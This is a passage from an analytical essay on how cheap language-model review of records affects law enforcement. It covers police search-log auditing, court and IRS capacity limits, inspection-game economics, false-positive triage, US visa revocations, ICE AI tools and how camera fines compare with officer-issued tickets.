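The software that reads citizens' messages can also read officials' search logs. In its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice obtained records of 230,000 number-plate searches made over two years. If each entry took 200 tokens to read and ten to label, Luna could check them all for less than $6.

The Norfolk logs also show why that might achieve little. Officers gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of the searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. A model cannot tell from "inv" whether an investigation existed. To check whether the plate was connected to a case, it would need a case number for every search and access to the case file.

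Many abuses could be detected without AI review. A simple program that counts searches could have found an officer who looked up the same people thousands of times. Departments often had the necessary records but did not examine them. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that, of the dozens of cases it analysed, internal investigations first uncovered only a few, and most emerged after victims complained. Reporters found others from odd patterns in published logs. In Milwaukee, two people learned from such logs that an officer had allegedly tracked them nearly 180 times in two months.

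Audits do catch misuse in some places. One in Little Rock, Arkansas, found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's license plate 28 times in ten days, and the department fired him.

Fox (2026) objects in *The Digital Panopticon* that logs record violations after they happen but do not prevent them. That objection holds for logs that nobody reads. If software checked each day's searches overnight, an officer who broke the rules could expect to be caught within days, and the economic argument that the certainty of punishment deters violations applies to police officers as much as to builders. The Institute for Justice doubts that checks inside a department can be enough and wants officers to obtain a warrant before searching.

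Auditing also requires knowing who is behind each search. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, and a deputy in Hall County, Georgia, ran searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access. Without further checks, the log would lead an auditor to the wrong person.

The hardest requirement for AI auditing is independence. Someone outside the agency has to receive the results and have the power to dismiss or prosecute the people responsible for misuse. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief allegedly used the cameras to track his ex-wife and told other officers to do the same. Sending audit results to him would have been useless. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a government approves of the misuse. Brin hoped that citizens could keep officials honest by watching them in return. In an early draft of his book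 *Future Imperfect*, Friedman answered that "it is the police who have the guns", so watching them does not help much.

### Removing the choice

Another reply is that automatic rules could leave officials with less discretion. A camera that flags every stolen car does so whoever is driving. In the hypothetical city with unlicensed hosts, software could choose by lottery the 1,000 suspects to be checked, so that no investigator could favour a friend or pursue a critic.

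Fox answers that automation replaces human bias with technical failure, and describes a Colorado driver whom police stopped repeatedly because cameras had misread his plate. Such errors are serious, but they are a different problem from misuse. A more direct objection is that someone still has to decide which offences the software looks for and whose records it reads. An official who cannot choose individual hosts could still order a search of the neighbourhoods that voted for the opposition.

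Automatic rules could prevent misuse only if they also covered those earlier decisions. The city would need to publish its search criteria, apply them to everyone, including its own officials, and record every exception. It would also need a narrower code, because if 95 per cent of adults had broken some rule, the city could not punish them all, and officials would soon regain their discretion by deciding which violations to ignore.

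### Abuses older than the software

Defenders of cheap AI review can fairly say that officials abused their power long before it existed. The Army compiled its files by hand, police can seize a driver's cash without any software, and the officers who looked up their ex-girlfriends used an ordinary database. If bad incentives cause the abuse, the remedy might be to change the incentives and keep the software.

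But this reply would show that cheap review is harmless only if officials were already monitoring as much as they wanted. The Army was not, because its analysts and filing clerks could not keep up. With a language model, the same officers could have read every report and linked the people named in them. The reply is a much stronger argument against relying on expense alone for protection, since expense did not stop the Army from watching protesters.

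## The case that human review, courts and evasion will limit enforcement

Most officials still need people to check suspicions, decide cases and carry out punishments, whether they want to use cheap AI review well or misuse it. On the bottleneck view, software that reads everything will mostly lengthen the queues at those stages, as in the invented city with unlicensed hosts, and offenders will learn to evade it.

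### Auditors and courts

The US tax agency, the IRS, has many offences to look for but too few staff. Americans leave an estimated $696 billion of tax unpaid each year, mostly by under-reporting income, according to Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the agency had 27,217 examination and collection staff at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 19,612 a year later and 17,517 by January 2026. It opened 30 per cent fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. In 2025 its audits led it to propose $26.8 billion in extra tax, about 4 per cent of the estimated amount left unpaid each year.

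The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA (2026), found that about a third of revenue agents had left. They check financial records against what people reported, so a language model could take over part of their work. It would help much less with interviewing a business owner or defending the result on appeal.

Courts have less to gain from faster reading. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, finished 114,490 cases in 2025, only 253 more than the year before, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Data*. Its open cases rose by 5,990 to 80,462, so it took on about 5 per cent more cases than it completed. If AI review sent it another 6,000 well-evidenced cases a year, the court would finish no more cases and its backlog would grow twice as fast. Magistrates' courts, which handle lesser offences, completed nearly 1.5 million cases that year.

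Inspections seem to reach a similar limit. *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (Tchuente, 2026) compared US food inspections across counties. Once the number of food businesses in a county passed a certain level, severe findings rose while inspection effort per business flattened or fell. Something other than overstretched inspectors may explain part of this pattern.

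### A firm that changes its conduct when caught

The textbook theory of inspection gives a much more hopeful prediction. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) sets out the standard inspection game, in which citizens choose whether to offend and inspectors choose whether to inspect. If an inspection costs *k* and catching an offender is worth *r* to the inspector, the equilibrium share of people who offend is *k*/*r*. With *r* at $100, cutting *k* from $20 to 20 cents reduces offending from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If more people offended than that, inspections would on average return more than they cost, so inspectors would inspect everyone and offending would stop being worthwhile.

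That game assumes that inspectors can look as often as they like and that a case ends once the offender is caught. In the model by Jin and colleagues, the regulator first commits to a detection technology, and the firm then decides whether to do harm. Each time the regulator catches it, the firm either stops or pays to redesign the conduct and start again undetected. A firm sanctioned for a misleading checkout page might, for example, start misleading customers through a chatbot. The law also caps the sanction, so the regulator cannot end the game with one ruinous penalty.

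A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the three equilibria arise. The firm earns $10,000 a month from the conduct, the sanction is $40,000 and a redesign costs $60,000. If the regulator has a probability *p* of recognising the conduct each month, each version of the conduct lasts 1/*p* months on average.

| Monthly chance of recognition | Average earnings from one version | Firm's best choice |
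|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500,000 | Redesign every time |
| 8% | $125,000 | Redesign every time |
| 12% | $83,000 | Offend until caught, then stop |
| 30% | $33,000 | Comply from the start |

A new version is worth launching if it earns more than the $100,000 that the redesign and the next sanction will cost. The firm therefore keeps redesigning until the chance of recognition reaches 10 per cent. If that chance is above 25 per cent, even the first version earns less than the sanction costs.

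Suppose 100 such firms exist and the regulator buys software that raises recognition from 2 to 8 per cent. The regulator then handles eight cases a month instead of two, but all 100 firms go on doing harm. Each case ends a firm's misconduct only when recognition passes 10 per cent. An investment in AI that leaves recognition below that level can therefore be worse than none, if the money had other uses.

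Firms can use AI as well. If it cuts the cost of a redesign to $10,000, the firm will keep redesigning until the chance of recognition reaches 20 per cent, so a regulator that had reached 12 per cent will again have to chase new versions. If the sanction were raised to $600,000, the firm would comply even with a 2 per cent chance of recognition.

A companion article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, argues that what matters most is how quickly an agency learns to recognise new patterns of conduct. It extends the argument from competition law to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. The idea that offenders redesign their conduct fits less well with offences that a person commits once or cannot easily vary. For example, an unlicensed host can reword an advert but still has to let the room.

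### Twenty thousand flags and a thousand reviews

Jin and colleagues also find that when the people reviewing the software's flags are already fully occupied, its false positive rate matters as much as how much it detects.

Suppose an office's staff can review 1,000 flags a month. Its old system produced 1,000 flags a month, half of them real violations, so the staff confirmed 500. New software reads far more records and produces 20,000 flags a month, but only 5 per cent are real violations. That share tends to fall when most of the people whose records the software reads have done nothing wrong. The software flags 1,000 real violations, twice as many as before, but if the staff pick 1,000 flags at random, they confirm only about 50.

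The office can avoid this by ranking the flags. For example, a stronger model could recheck them and discard those that seem mistaken, and the staff could review as many of the rest as they can.

| Real violations kept | False flags kept | Flags left | Violations confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no second look) | 100% | 20,000 | 50 |
| 80% | 10% | 2,700 | 296 |
| 80% | 5% | 1,750 | 457 |
| 100% | 5% | 1,950 | 513 |
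| 80% | 1% | 990 | 800 |

Compared with the third row, a model that lost no real violations would add 56 confirmed cases. A model that kept only 1 per cent of the false flags would add 343, because the office is short of staff time and false flags take up most of it.

GPT-6 Astra could review all 20,000 files a second time for about $900, if each file runs to 2,000 tokens and the model writes 500 tokens about it. A competent manager would therefore avoid the fall from 500 to 50. Getting false flags down to 1 per cent is harder, because two models may well make the same mistake on an ambiguous message.

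An office that ranks flags may also miss changes among those it discards. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) points out that an enforcer who trusts a predictive algorithm may stop monitoring people who look safe, and so stop learning about them. In the last row of the table, the 19,010 discarded flags contain 200 real violations, about 1 per cent. The office could use 100 reviews a month to check a random sample of the discards and see whether that share is rising. But it would then confirm about 70 fewer violations, and a manager under pressure to show results may not accept that.

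A ranking also affects enforcement only if staff follow it. ACUS (2024), a US federal body that studies how agencies work, describes the Securities and Exchange Commission using machine learning to spot suspicious filings and the Environmental Protection Agency experimenting with software that chooses sites to inspect. It is uncertain whether inspectors follow such advice. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a planned experiment to test this with Clean Air Act inspectors, but there are no results yet.

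### Reviewers under pressure

People check less carefully when work piles up, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, argue that this is rational. In their model, AI drafts a piece of work, a person checks it, and any mistake the person misses comes back later as extra work. When the team is busy, each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers check only the drafts that look risky and spend less time even on those. In an enforcement office, reviewers would confirm more of the software's flags without checking them.

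Their formula for the average wait before someone starts on a case is

*W* = λ · E[*T*²] / (2(1 − λ · E[*T*])),

where λ is the number of cases arriving per minute, *T* is the human time each case takes, in minutes, E stands for the average, and one person does the work. Because *T* is squared, a few very long cases can do more damage than many short ones.

Suppose an investigator takes an hour to write up a case by hand. With an AI draft, she needs only 20 minutes to check it, but one draft in ten contains a mistake that takes five hours to correct after an appeal. Her average time per case falls to 50 minutes. But if cases arrive every 80 minutes on average, the average wait before she starts a case rises from an hour and a half to nearly three hours, because other cases have to wait while she corrects the mistakes.

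AI helps much more when the office is nearly overwhelmed. If cases arrive every 62 minutes, it cuts the average wait from 15 hours to just over seven. But if mistakes get through in 15 per cent of drafts, the average case takes 65 minutes, so the queue keeps growing. Faster drafting relieves an overloaded office only if checking and repairs take less time than doing the work by hand.

### When nobody comes to inspect

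A shortage of inspectors can also change what people believe about the agency. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models a firm that does not know whether its inspector works normally and chooses how hard to try, or is so constrained that audits rarely happen. The firm sees only whether an audit takes place and, if so, its findings.

In one of his numerical examples, a normal inspector who tries as hard as possible completes an audit in 80 per cent of periods, and a constrained one in 2 per cent. The firm at first thinks the two types are equally likely, so it expects an audit with a probability of 41 per cent. Then a period passes without an audit, which would happen 98 per cent of the time with a constrained inspector and 20 per cent with a normal one. The firm now thinks there is an 83 per cent chance that its inspector is constrained, and a 15 per cent chance of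 an audit in the next period. Given the example's gains and penalties, a firm that thought only about the next period would comply if the chance of an audit were above 22 per cent, so it now breaks the rule.

Violations have become common, so the normal inspector has good reason to work hard, but was already working as hard as possible. Lukyanov calls this the capacity trap. In such a trap, bonuses or tougher targets may do little for deterrence if inspectors lack access, support staff or legal authority.

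The model is purely theoretical and does not involve AI. It also assumes that a firm loses all its future business with the regulator once caught, which fits a licence holder better than a taxpayer who pays a penalty and carries on. Firms that care about the future hold out for longer. For them, Lukyanov proves only that a long enough run of missed audits must lead to the trap. In the same example, the number of missed audits that guarantees this ranges from 61 to nearly 10,000, depending on the firm's patience. An audit that finds nothing can restore some of the firm's respect for the inspector.

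The distinction between effort and capacity still matters when an agency buys software. A firm cannot see that a model has flagged its records. If the agency has too few inspectors to follow up, the firm still hears nothing and may draw the same conclusion as before.

### Keeping out of the records

Offenders can also keep evidence away from the software by switching to encrypted messages or talking face to face. Changing their wording protects them less than it did against keyword filters, because language models can often interpret euphemisms.

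How well evasion works depends on who has to understand the message. Two people who know each other can agree on a private code, but a builder who offers strangers cheap rubble clearance has to write an advert they can understand, and a model can probably interpret it too. If he stops advertising to avoid detection, he loses customers, and the county has reduced dumping even though it hasn't caught him.

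Evasion makes the flags less useful. Suppose 1,000 of the office's 20,000 flags identify real violators, and half of those violators move to channels the office cannot read while innocent people write as before. The software then produces 19,500 flags, and the share that are correct falls from 5 to 2.6 per cent. The office also cannot easily tell whether people have stopped offending or only stopped writing about it.

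### Cheaper fines and hearings

The best reply to the bottleneck view is that governments can make the later stages cheaper too, and the IRS has already done some of this. Its revenue from audits fell by 35 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, but its total enforcement revenue fell by only 5 per cent, to $93.8 billion. *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that revenue from collection was 17 per cent higher than two years earlier, mainly because of automated notices. The agency sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed a return, after sending none in 2023.

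Some of that growth was a return to normal after the agency intermittently paused the notices during the pandemic. But the notices were still a significant part of enforcement. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes that unpaid balances bring in the vast majority of enforcement revenue, while audits often take years. An agency can therefore lose many of its auditors and still collect most of the money. The notices work best when the violation is obvious from the file, as with a missing return, and are much less useful for finding unrecorded cash income.

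A government can penalize still more people by making the accused act first. An agency can impose an administrative fine itself, and the person then has to appeal. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who fails to respond in time. Suppose the invented city sends a $500 fine to all 8,000 hosts whose files the software has read, and each fine becomes final unless the host contests it within 30 days. If 5 per cent contest, the tribunal has 400 cases to hear, which is within its limit of 600. The other 7,600 hosts owe the money, compared with 500 hosts when investigators had to check each case first.

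The city gained all this because people did not object, and its evidence is no better than before. Investigators could prove only half of the cases they checked. At that rate, the city could have proved at most 4,000 of the 7,600 uncontested fines, so at least 3,600 hosts owe a fine that it could not have proved. All the hosts in this example had broken the rule, but real software would also fine hosts who had not.

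The scheme also works only if few people appeal, and language models make appeals easier to write. If 30 per cent of hosts contested their fines, the tribunal would have 2,400 cases, or four years' work. Machine-drafted reports would help the city prepare its side, unless correcting them took up the time officials had saved.

### What law and politics will allow

These shortcuts are easiest to introduce for small fines, and American law restricts their use for some larger ones. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, so the agency cannot impose those penalties through its own judges.

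Politics recently limited efforts to speed up trials in Britain. In October 2026 the government dropped a plan to let judges hear more criminal cases without a jury, although the Crown Court backlog had reached a record of nearly 81,000 cases. *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (Ministry of Justice, 2026) quotes the justice secretary, Alex Norris, as saying he had "heard the strength of feeling". *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (Lithgow, 2026) reports that he also called the change "complicated to implement" and said it would have slowed down the other reforms.

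The government still planned to let judges try long, technical fraud cases without a jury, let magistrates pass longer sentences, and stop defendants accused of relatively minor crimes from insisting on a jury. It mentioned AI only as a way to help schedule cases. Fraud leaves extensive records, so it is one area where cheap AI review and faster trials could reinforce each other.

Voters may object to automatic penalties even for minor offences. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a Maryland highway where a driver who obeyed the 55-mile-an-hour limit would risk being hit from behind. He calls strict laws with little enforcement "optimal hypocrisy" because they satisfy the activists who wanted them. A government that fined every driver who broke that limit would soon face pressure to raise it or switch off the system.

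Cheap review will therefore probably increase the number of fines much faster than the number of prison sentences. Even if Parliament made trials quicker, the state would still need space to imprison the people it convicted. In June 2026, prisons in England and Wales held 85,858 people and had room for 3,262 more.

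## Which offences are pursued once review is cheap

Cheap review changes the enforcement of minor offences more than that of serious ones. States already look for serious offences when review is expensive, and cheaper review only leads them to look harder. But they start pursuing many minor offences only once review is cheap enough to make looking for them worthwhile.

### The price at which a state starts looking

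In the economic model, the county with the rubble problem keeps adding detection until (*h* − *pf*) · *z*(*pf*) · *f* equals *k*. To find out whether it should look at all, set *p* to zero. The left side becomes the value of the very first bit of monitoring, so the county should start only if

*k* < *h* · *z*(0) · *f*.

Here *z*(0) is the share of people, per dollar of gain, who gain almost nothing from the offence. These people stop first when detection becomes possible, and each one who stops spares society nearly the full harm. For dumped rubble the threshold is $1,000 × 1/2,000 × $10,000, or $5,000, so the county monitors dumping even when *k* is $2,500.

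Suppose the county also requires a permit for a garage sale. Each of 10,000 residents holds one sale a year. A sale without a permit does $10 of harm by blocking neighbours' driveways, and the maximum fine is $100. Skipping the permit saves each resident between $0 and $20 in fees and time, and these savings are spread evenly across residents, so *z* is 1/20. The threshold is $10 × 1/20 × $100, or $50.

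At the old price of $2,500, the county ignores garage sales and no one buys a permit. At $25, the condition becomes (10 − 100*p*) × 5 = 25, which gives a detection probability of 5 per cent. A quarter of the residents now buy permits, and the county fines 375 of the others.

| Offence | Fines a year at *k* = $2,500 | Fines a year at *k* = $25 | Yearly benefit of the lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
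| Dumping rubble | 375 | 500 | $1.85 million |
| Garage sale without a permit | 0 | 375 | $6,250 |

Three quarters of the additional fines are for garage sales, but these fines provide about 0.3 per cent of the benefit. Nearly all the benefit comes from less dumping, so counting fines would give the misleading impression that the county had become petty.

The threshold leaves out the cost of imposing a fine. If each fine costs the county *m* dollars to issue and collect, the condition for garage sales becomes *k* + *m* < $50, because every resident is an offender at the start. If *k* is $25, the garage sale rule stays unenforced whenever *m* is above $25. An automatic notice might cost less than that, but a hearing would cost far more.

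The condition can also mislead when hardly anyone's gain from the offence is near zero. If every resident saved at least $3 by skipping the permit, a little monitoring would deter nobody, but more might still be worthwhile.

### One reading, every rule

These calculations count the cost of each search separately. Shavell (1991), in *Specific versus General Enforcement of Law*, calls this specific enforcement, which can detect only one kind of harmful act. In general enforcement, the same effort can detect many kinds. His example is a police officer on patrol. Polinsky and Shavell add a tax auditor, who may find several different infractions in one return.

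Language models make it practical to check the same records against many more rules. Suppose the city with unlicensed hosts has 300 minor rules, which take up 30,000 tokens. GPT-6 Luna can read all 8,000 host files, at 2,000 tokens each, for $1.60. Including the whole rulebook with every batch of 100 files adds 24 cents. The model might miss violations when checking for 300 things at once, but the city could run ten passes with 30 rules each for about $16.

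General enforcement removes most of the protection that minor offenders had when each offence had to justify a search of its own. Once a county pays to read messages for signs of dumping, it can detect illegal garage sales in the same messages at almost no extra cost. It will leave the garage sales alone only if fining people is too expensive or a rule requires it to ignore what it finds.

Using one search for all offences also changes the best penalties. In the basic model, when each offence has its own search, the best fine for every offence is the highest possible. With a shared search, the county cannot look less often for garage sales without also missing people who dump asbestos, and it cannot compensate by raising the fine for dumping, which is already as high as they can pay. The probability of detection, *p*, therefore has to be high enough for the worst offence, and the right fine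 for any other offence is its harm divided by *p*.

| Offence | Harm | Best fine if *p* is 10% | Best fine if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage sale without a permit | $10 | $100 | $20 |
| Dumping plain rubble | $1,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Dumping asbestos | $5,000 | $10,000 (too low to deter fully) | $10,000 |

Shavell concludes that penalties should rise with harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts. A city that checks every file against every rule but keeps the large fines it set when it rarely caught anyone would punish small offences far too heavily.

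### Where the proof lies

Software that reads records can find only the offences that leave traces in them.

| Offence | Main proof | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared income | Tax returns, bank reports, invoices | Tracing cash, arguing about deductions |
| Benefit fraud | Claim forms, payroll and tenancy records | Establishing who lives in a household |
| Unlicensed letting or trading | Adverts, messages, the licence register | Confirming who ran the business |
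| Overstaying a visa | Entry, exit and visa files | Finding the person |
| Unlawful speech | The post or message | Judging meaning and intent |
| Burglary | Physical traces, stolen goods, witnesses | Most of the investigation |
| Assault | Injuries, witnesses, sometimes footage | Most of the investigation |

Speech offences are unusual because the recorded words are themselves the offence. An investigator who finds an advert for an illegal room rental still has to show that somebody rented the room out, whereas one who finds an unlawful threat in a message already has the act on record. Proving that the writer meant the threat can be much harder.

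How easily an offence can be proved from records does not depend on how serious it is. A company that hides $50 million from the tax authorities leaves far more records than someone who steals a sandwich. Burglary and assault can also leave records that agencies can use. A burglar may boast in a message, and once police have recorded an arrest for assault, another agency can act on that record without investigating the assault. Such use of arrest records matters a great deal in immigration enforcement.

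### Old records and geofence warrants

An agency with an archive can also look for offences that people committed when nobody was reviewing the records. If the county has six years of local adverts, a resident who held a sale without a permit every year could face six fines totalling $600. He had no chance of being caught when he decided to hold each sale, so the fines prevent none of the six. They may discourage a seventh, but a single fine would probably discourage it just as well. The economic case for punishing old minor offences is therefore weak.

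Time limits on prosecution give some protection, but they help less when the consequence is not a criminal punishment. For example, an official deciding whether to withdraw a visa may consider an old post that broke no law.

Police requests for archived location data grew quickly once the data became easy to search. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*, it received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Detectives had always wanted to know who was near a crime scene, and now they could request that information from a company that had it on file. Requests increased even though each one needed a warrant and it was uncertain how often the technique worked.

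The Court describes geofence warrants as a way to solve crimes that are otherwise hard to solve, such as the robbery in *Chatrie*. Searches that take little effort can therefore help police solve serious crimes as well as trivial ones. The counts do not separate the warrants by offence, so they are better evidence of how fast demand can grow than of which offences police chose to pursue. Google says it can no longer answer such requests because the data is now held on users' own devices.

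### Three hundred thousand visas

US immigration is the clearest recent example of large-scale record checking. In August 2025 the State Department said it was continuously vetting all 55 million holders of US visas. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the checks cover visa holders' social media accounts, their criminal and immigration records in their home countries, and any violations of American law.

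The State Department had revoked more than 100,000 visas by 12 January 2026, 175,000 by 10 August and 300,000 by 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026). The pace rose from about 360 a day between January and August to about 1,760 a day between August and October. Part of the increase may come from a plan to revoke the visas of up to 200,000 people who had entered as tourists or business visitors and then sought asylum. *US plans mass visa revocation for asylum seekers* (Chabba, 2026) described the plan in August. To find these people, an agency only has to match a list of visas with a list of asylum claims, which ordinary database software could do decades ago.

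Officials present the programme as a response to crime. Greene (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*, reports that the department said most revocations followed "law enforcement encounters" and that the leading causes were assault, drunk driving, theft and drug crimes. The department gave examples but no evidence or names. Fox News' *Trump administration revokes record 85,000 visas in sweeping immigration crackdown* reports that drunk driving, assault and theft accounted for almost half of the revocations in 2025.

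Assault is near the top of this list, even though it is hard to prove from records, because the State Department did not have to prove it in court. The department claims broad discretion to revoke visas, so it could act on the record that local police had already made of an encounter.

The department also revoked visas over speech. Greene mentions several people who had celebrated the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, including one who wrote that he "died too late". Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, had asked the public to send him such remarks and promised that consular officials would monitor the replies, so volunteers did some of the searching.

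The department has meanwhile made social media checks routine. The United Auto Workers and two other unions are suing to stop what they call surveillance of disfavoured opinions. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) says the checks spread from people travelling to Harvard in May 2025 to all applicants for student and exchange visas in June, and then to skilled workers and their families in December. It also alleges that a State Department initiative called "Catch and Revoke" includes AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of students' accounts. The unions take that description from a news report, and no court has yet ruled that it is accurate.

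Evidence from a related trial in July 2025 suggests that people did much of the selection in the best-known cases. A government "Tiger Team" relied mainly on Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that lists students and academics it accuses of anti-Israel speech, so someone outside government had already found the speech and identified the speakers. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends With Court's Ruling to Come*, the team rapidly produced about 200 reports from the site's list of 5,000 people.

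A language model could have helped the team review the rest of the list for a few hundred dollars, but the officials would still have had to decide what to do about each person.

### Which tools use language models

Agencies and their critics both use the term "AI" to describe tools of very different ages. Law enforcement is the leading use of AI at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In 2025, the department rated 35 of its law enforcement tools as "high impact", meaning that officials use the output as a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety.

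The best-documented language model, which is not among those 35, sorts tips that the public sends through the website of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE has used it since 2 May 2025. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's public inventory, the model writes a short English summary of each tip, whatever its language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. This helps analysts find urgent tips faster. Palantir supplies the system, which runs on commercial models without further training on agency data.

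Immigration Impact describes two tools that use other forms of AI to examine social media and email. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) covers several more, including software that flags asylum applications.

| Tool | What it does | Known to use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| ICE tip processing | Summarises and sorts tips from the public | Yes |
| "Catch and Revoke" | Allegedly reviews students' social media accounts | No |
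| Asylum Text Analytics | Flags asylum applications and monitors the lawyers who prepare them | No |
| Babel | Collects, translates and analyses travellers' posts | No |
| Email Analytics | Looks for leads in email, audio and video | No |
| Hurricane Score | Estimated whether a migrant under supervision would abscond | No |
| Mobile Fortify | Matches faces and fingerprints with agency files | No |

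A "no" in the table means that no public evidence shows that the tool uses a language model, though some of these tools may use one now. The public inventory is incomplete. Mackler cites records showing that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the inventory listed 23.

ICE is also preparing to review far more speech than its staff could read. It plans to hire nearly 30 contractors to watch social media around the clock, and it has bought access to a platform that can reportedly analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. That would be about 270 million posts a day for each contractor, so software will have to choose nearly everything they see.

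The later stages of enforcement are growing as well. Mackler reports that 13 companies have contracts to trace people for ICE, each taking up to 50,000 cases a month. Together they could look for up to 650,000 people a month, although finding an address is much easier than making an arrest.

### Tax, online speech and censorship

Tax agencies began using AI to choose audits before the current language models existed. In September 2023 the IRS announced that machine learning would help it select large partnerships to audit, starting with 75 whose assets averaged more than $10 billion. This choice fits the economic view, since the sums are large and the evidence is on paper. But audits like these need experienced staff, many of whom have since left. Meanwhile, the agency has sent more automated notices about missing returns.

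The Times reported in April 2025 that British police had made more than 12,000 arrests in 2023, or about 33 a day, under two laws against offensive or threatening communications, up from fewer than 8,000 in 2019. These arrests show that police will pursue speech in large numbers when the evidence is a screenshot, but they don't show that AI found the messages. The laws also cover threats to a former partner, which victims can report themselves. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that Britain's intelligence agencies probably use AI to analyse sentiment and map relationships, but its evidence is limited to leaks, procurement notices and official hints.

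In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leak from China of 133,000 pieces of writing, taken from a system that used a language model to flag politically sensitive material. One was a complaint about rural poverty, and another was about police officers who extorted money from business owners. A keyword filter could easily miss such complaints. The leak did not show who had built the system, which appears to have been meant to find and control opinions rather than to prosecute the writers.

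### Harm, ease of proof and politics

The IRS has lost many of its enforcement staff. The 2025 tax-and-spending law gave DHS $165 billion and ICE about $86 billion, according to beSpacific's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026). If states pursued the most harmful offences first, the United States would instead be using AI review to collect more tax, because the unpaid amount is very large and much of the proof is in records.

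Politics better explains that choice, because the administration had promised an immigration crackdown, and the money and new tools followed. Ease of proof cannot explain it, since officials can prove many tax violations from files, as they can many immigration violations.

In immigration, the government seems to choose most cases because they are easy to prove. The State Department mainly revoked the visas of people already in police records, then prepared to revoke those of people whose asylum claims had put them on a list. The known speech cases were chosen for political reasons, but there are far fewer of them. UAW's complaint cites a news report of six revocations over comments about Kirk by October 2025, compared with 85,000 revocations of all kinds that year.

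Officials would reply that they choose people with arrests because those people are dangerous, which is partly right for assault and drunk driving. For those offences, an agency looking for harm would pick many of the same people as one looking for easy cases. The asylum plan fits the search for easy cases better, because applying for asylum does no obvious harm but applicants are very easy to find in a database. Greene adds that most people ICE has detained in Trump's second term had no criminal conviction.

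Political priorities and ease of proof together best predict which offences are pursued. Political priorities determine which area of law gets the money, and ease of proof determines most of the cases within it. Harm matters less than the economic view recommends, though police use of location data in robberies shows that it still has some influence. Most of this evidence comes from one country under one administration, and much of the checking needed no language model. A government more interested in pursuing landlords or polluters could use the same tools against them, and would probably start with those whose violations were already in its files.

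## Whether penalties fall when detection rises

Penalties sometimes fall when the state starts catching more offenders, as happened after traffic cameras made two common offences easy to detect. But the reasons have often been practical, such as the difficulty of proving who was driving. One government that objected to mass ticketing banned the cameras instead of cutting the fine.

### The same fine, 25 times as harsh

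In the invented city, one unlicensed host in 50 receives a $500 fine, so the expected penalty is $10. If cheap review and faster hearings raise that rate to one in two, the expected penalty rises to $250, although nobody has amended the law. To keep it at $10, the city would have to cut the fine to $20.

The old expected fine of $10 may have been too low. Skipping the licence saves a host $40, so a city that wants every host to buy one now needs a fine of a little over $80, still far below $500. A state has a better reason to leave a penalty unchanged if the expected penalty used to be almost zero, as Polinsky and Shavell thought it was for American tax evasion.

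If the fine stays the same when detection rises, it is hardest on people who break the rule out of habit. With a $500 fine, a driver who goes slightly too fast past the same school 200 times a year could expect four fines, or $2,000, at the old detection rate and 100 fines, or $50,000, at the new one. He would probably slow down when the first notice arrived, but by then he might owe for several more trips.

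In June 2025, Toronto's council asked whether the city could limit the number of speed-camera tickets an owner received before the first one came in the post. City of Toronto's *Feasibility of Limiting the Number of Automated Speed Enforcement Infractions* (2025) warned against such a limit. Staff feared that it would let drivers go on speeding near schools, and the city's lawyers thought it might exceed the council's powers, because the province makes the speeding law. Officials who see fines accumulate may therefore be unable to reduce them.

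### What a camera ticket costs

Cameras allow a fairly direct test of the economic prediction, because either a camera or a police officer can ticket a driver for the same offence. In many places an officer's ticket also puts points on the driver's licence, and drivers with enough points can lose their licence.

| Place and offence | Ticket from an officer | Ticket from a camera |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, speeding (first offence) | $90 to $600, an $88 surcharge and 4 to 11 points | $50, no points |
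| California, running a red light, older camera programmes | About $500 and one point | About $500 and one point |
| California, running a red light, programmes under a 2025 law | About $500 and one point | $100 to $500, no points |
| Queensland, driving 11 or 12 km/h too fast, since July 2022 | A$431 and three points | A$431 and three points |

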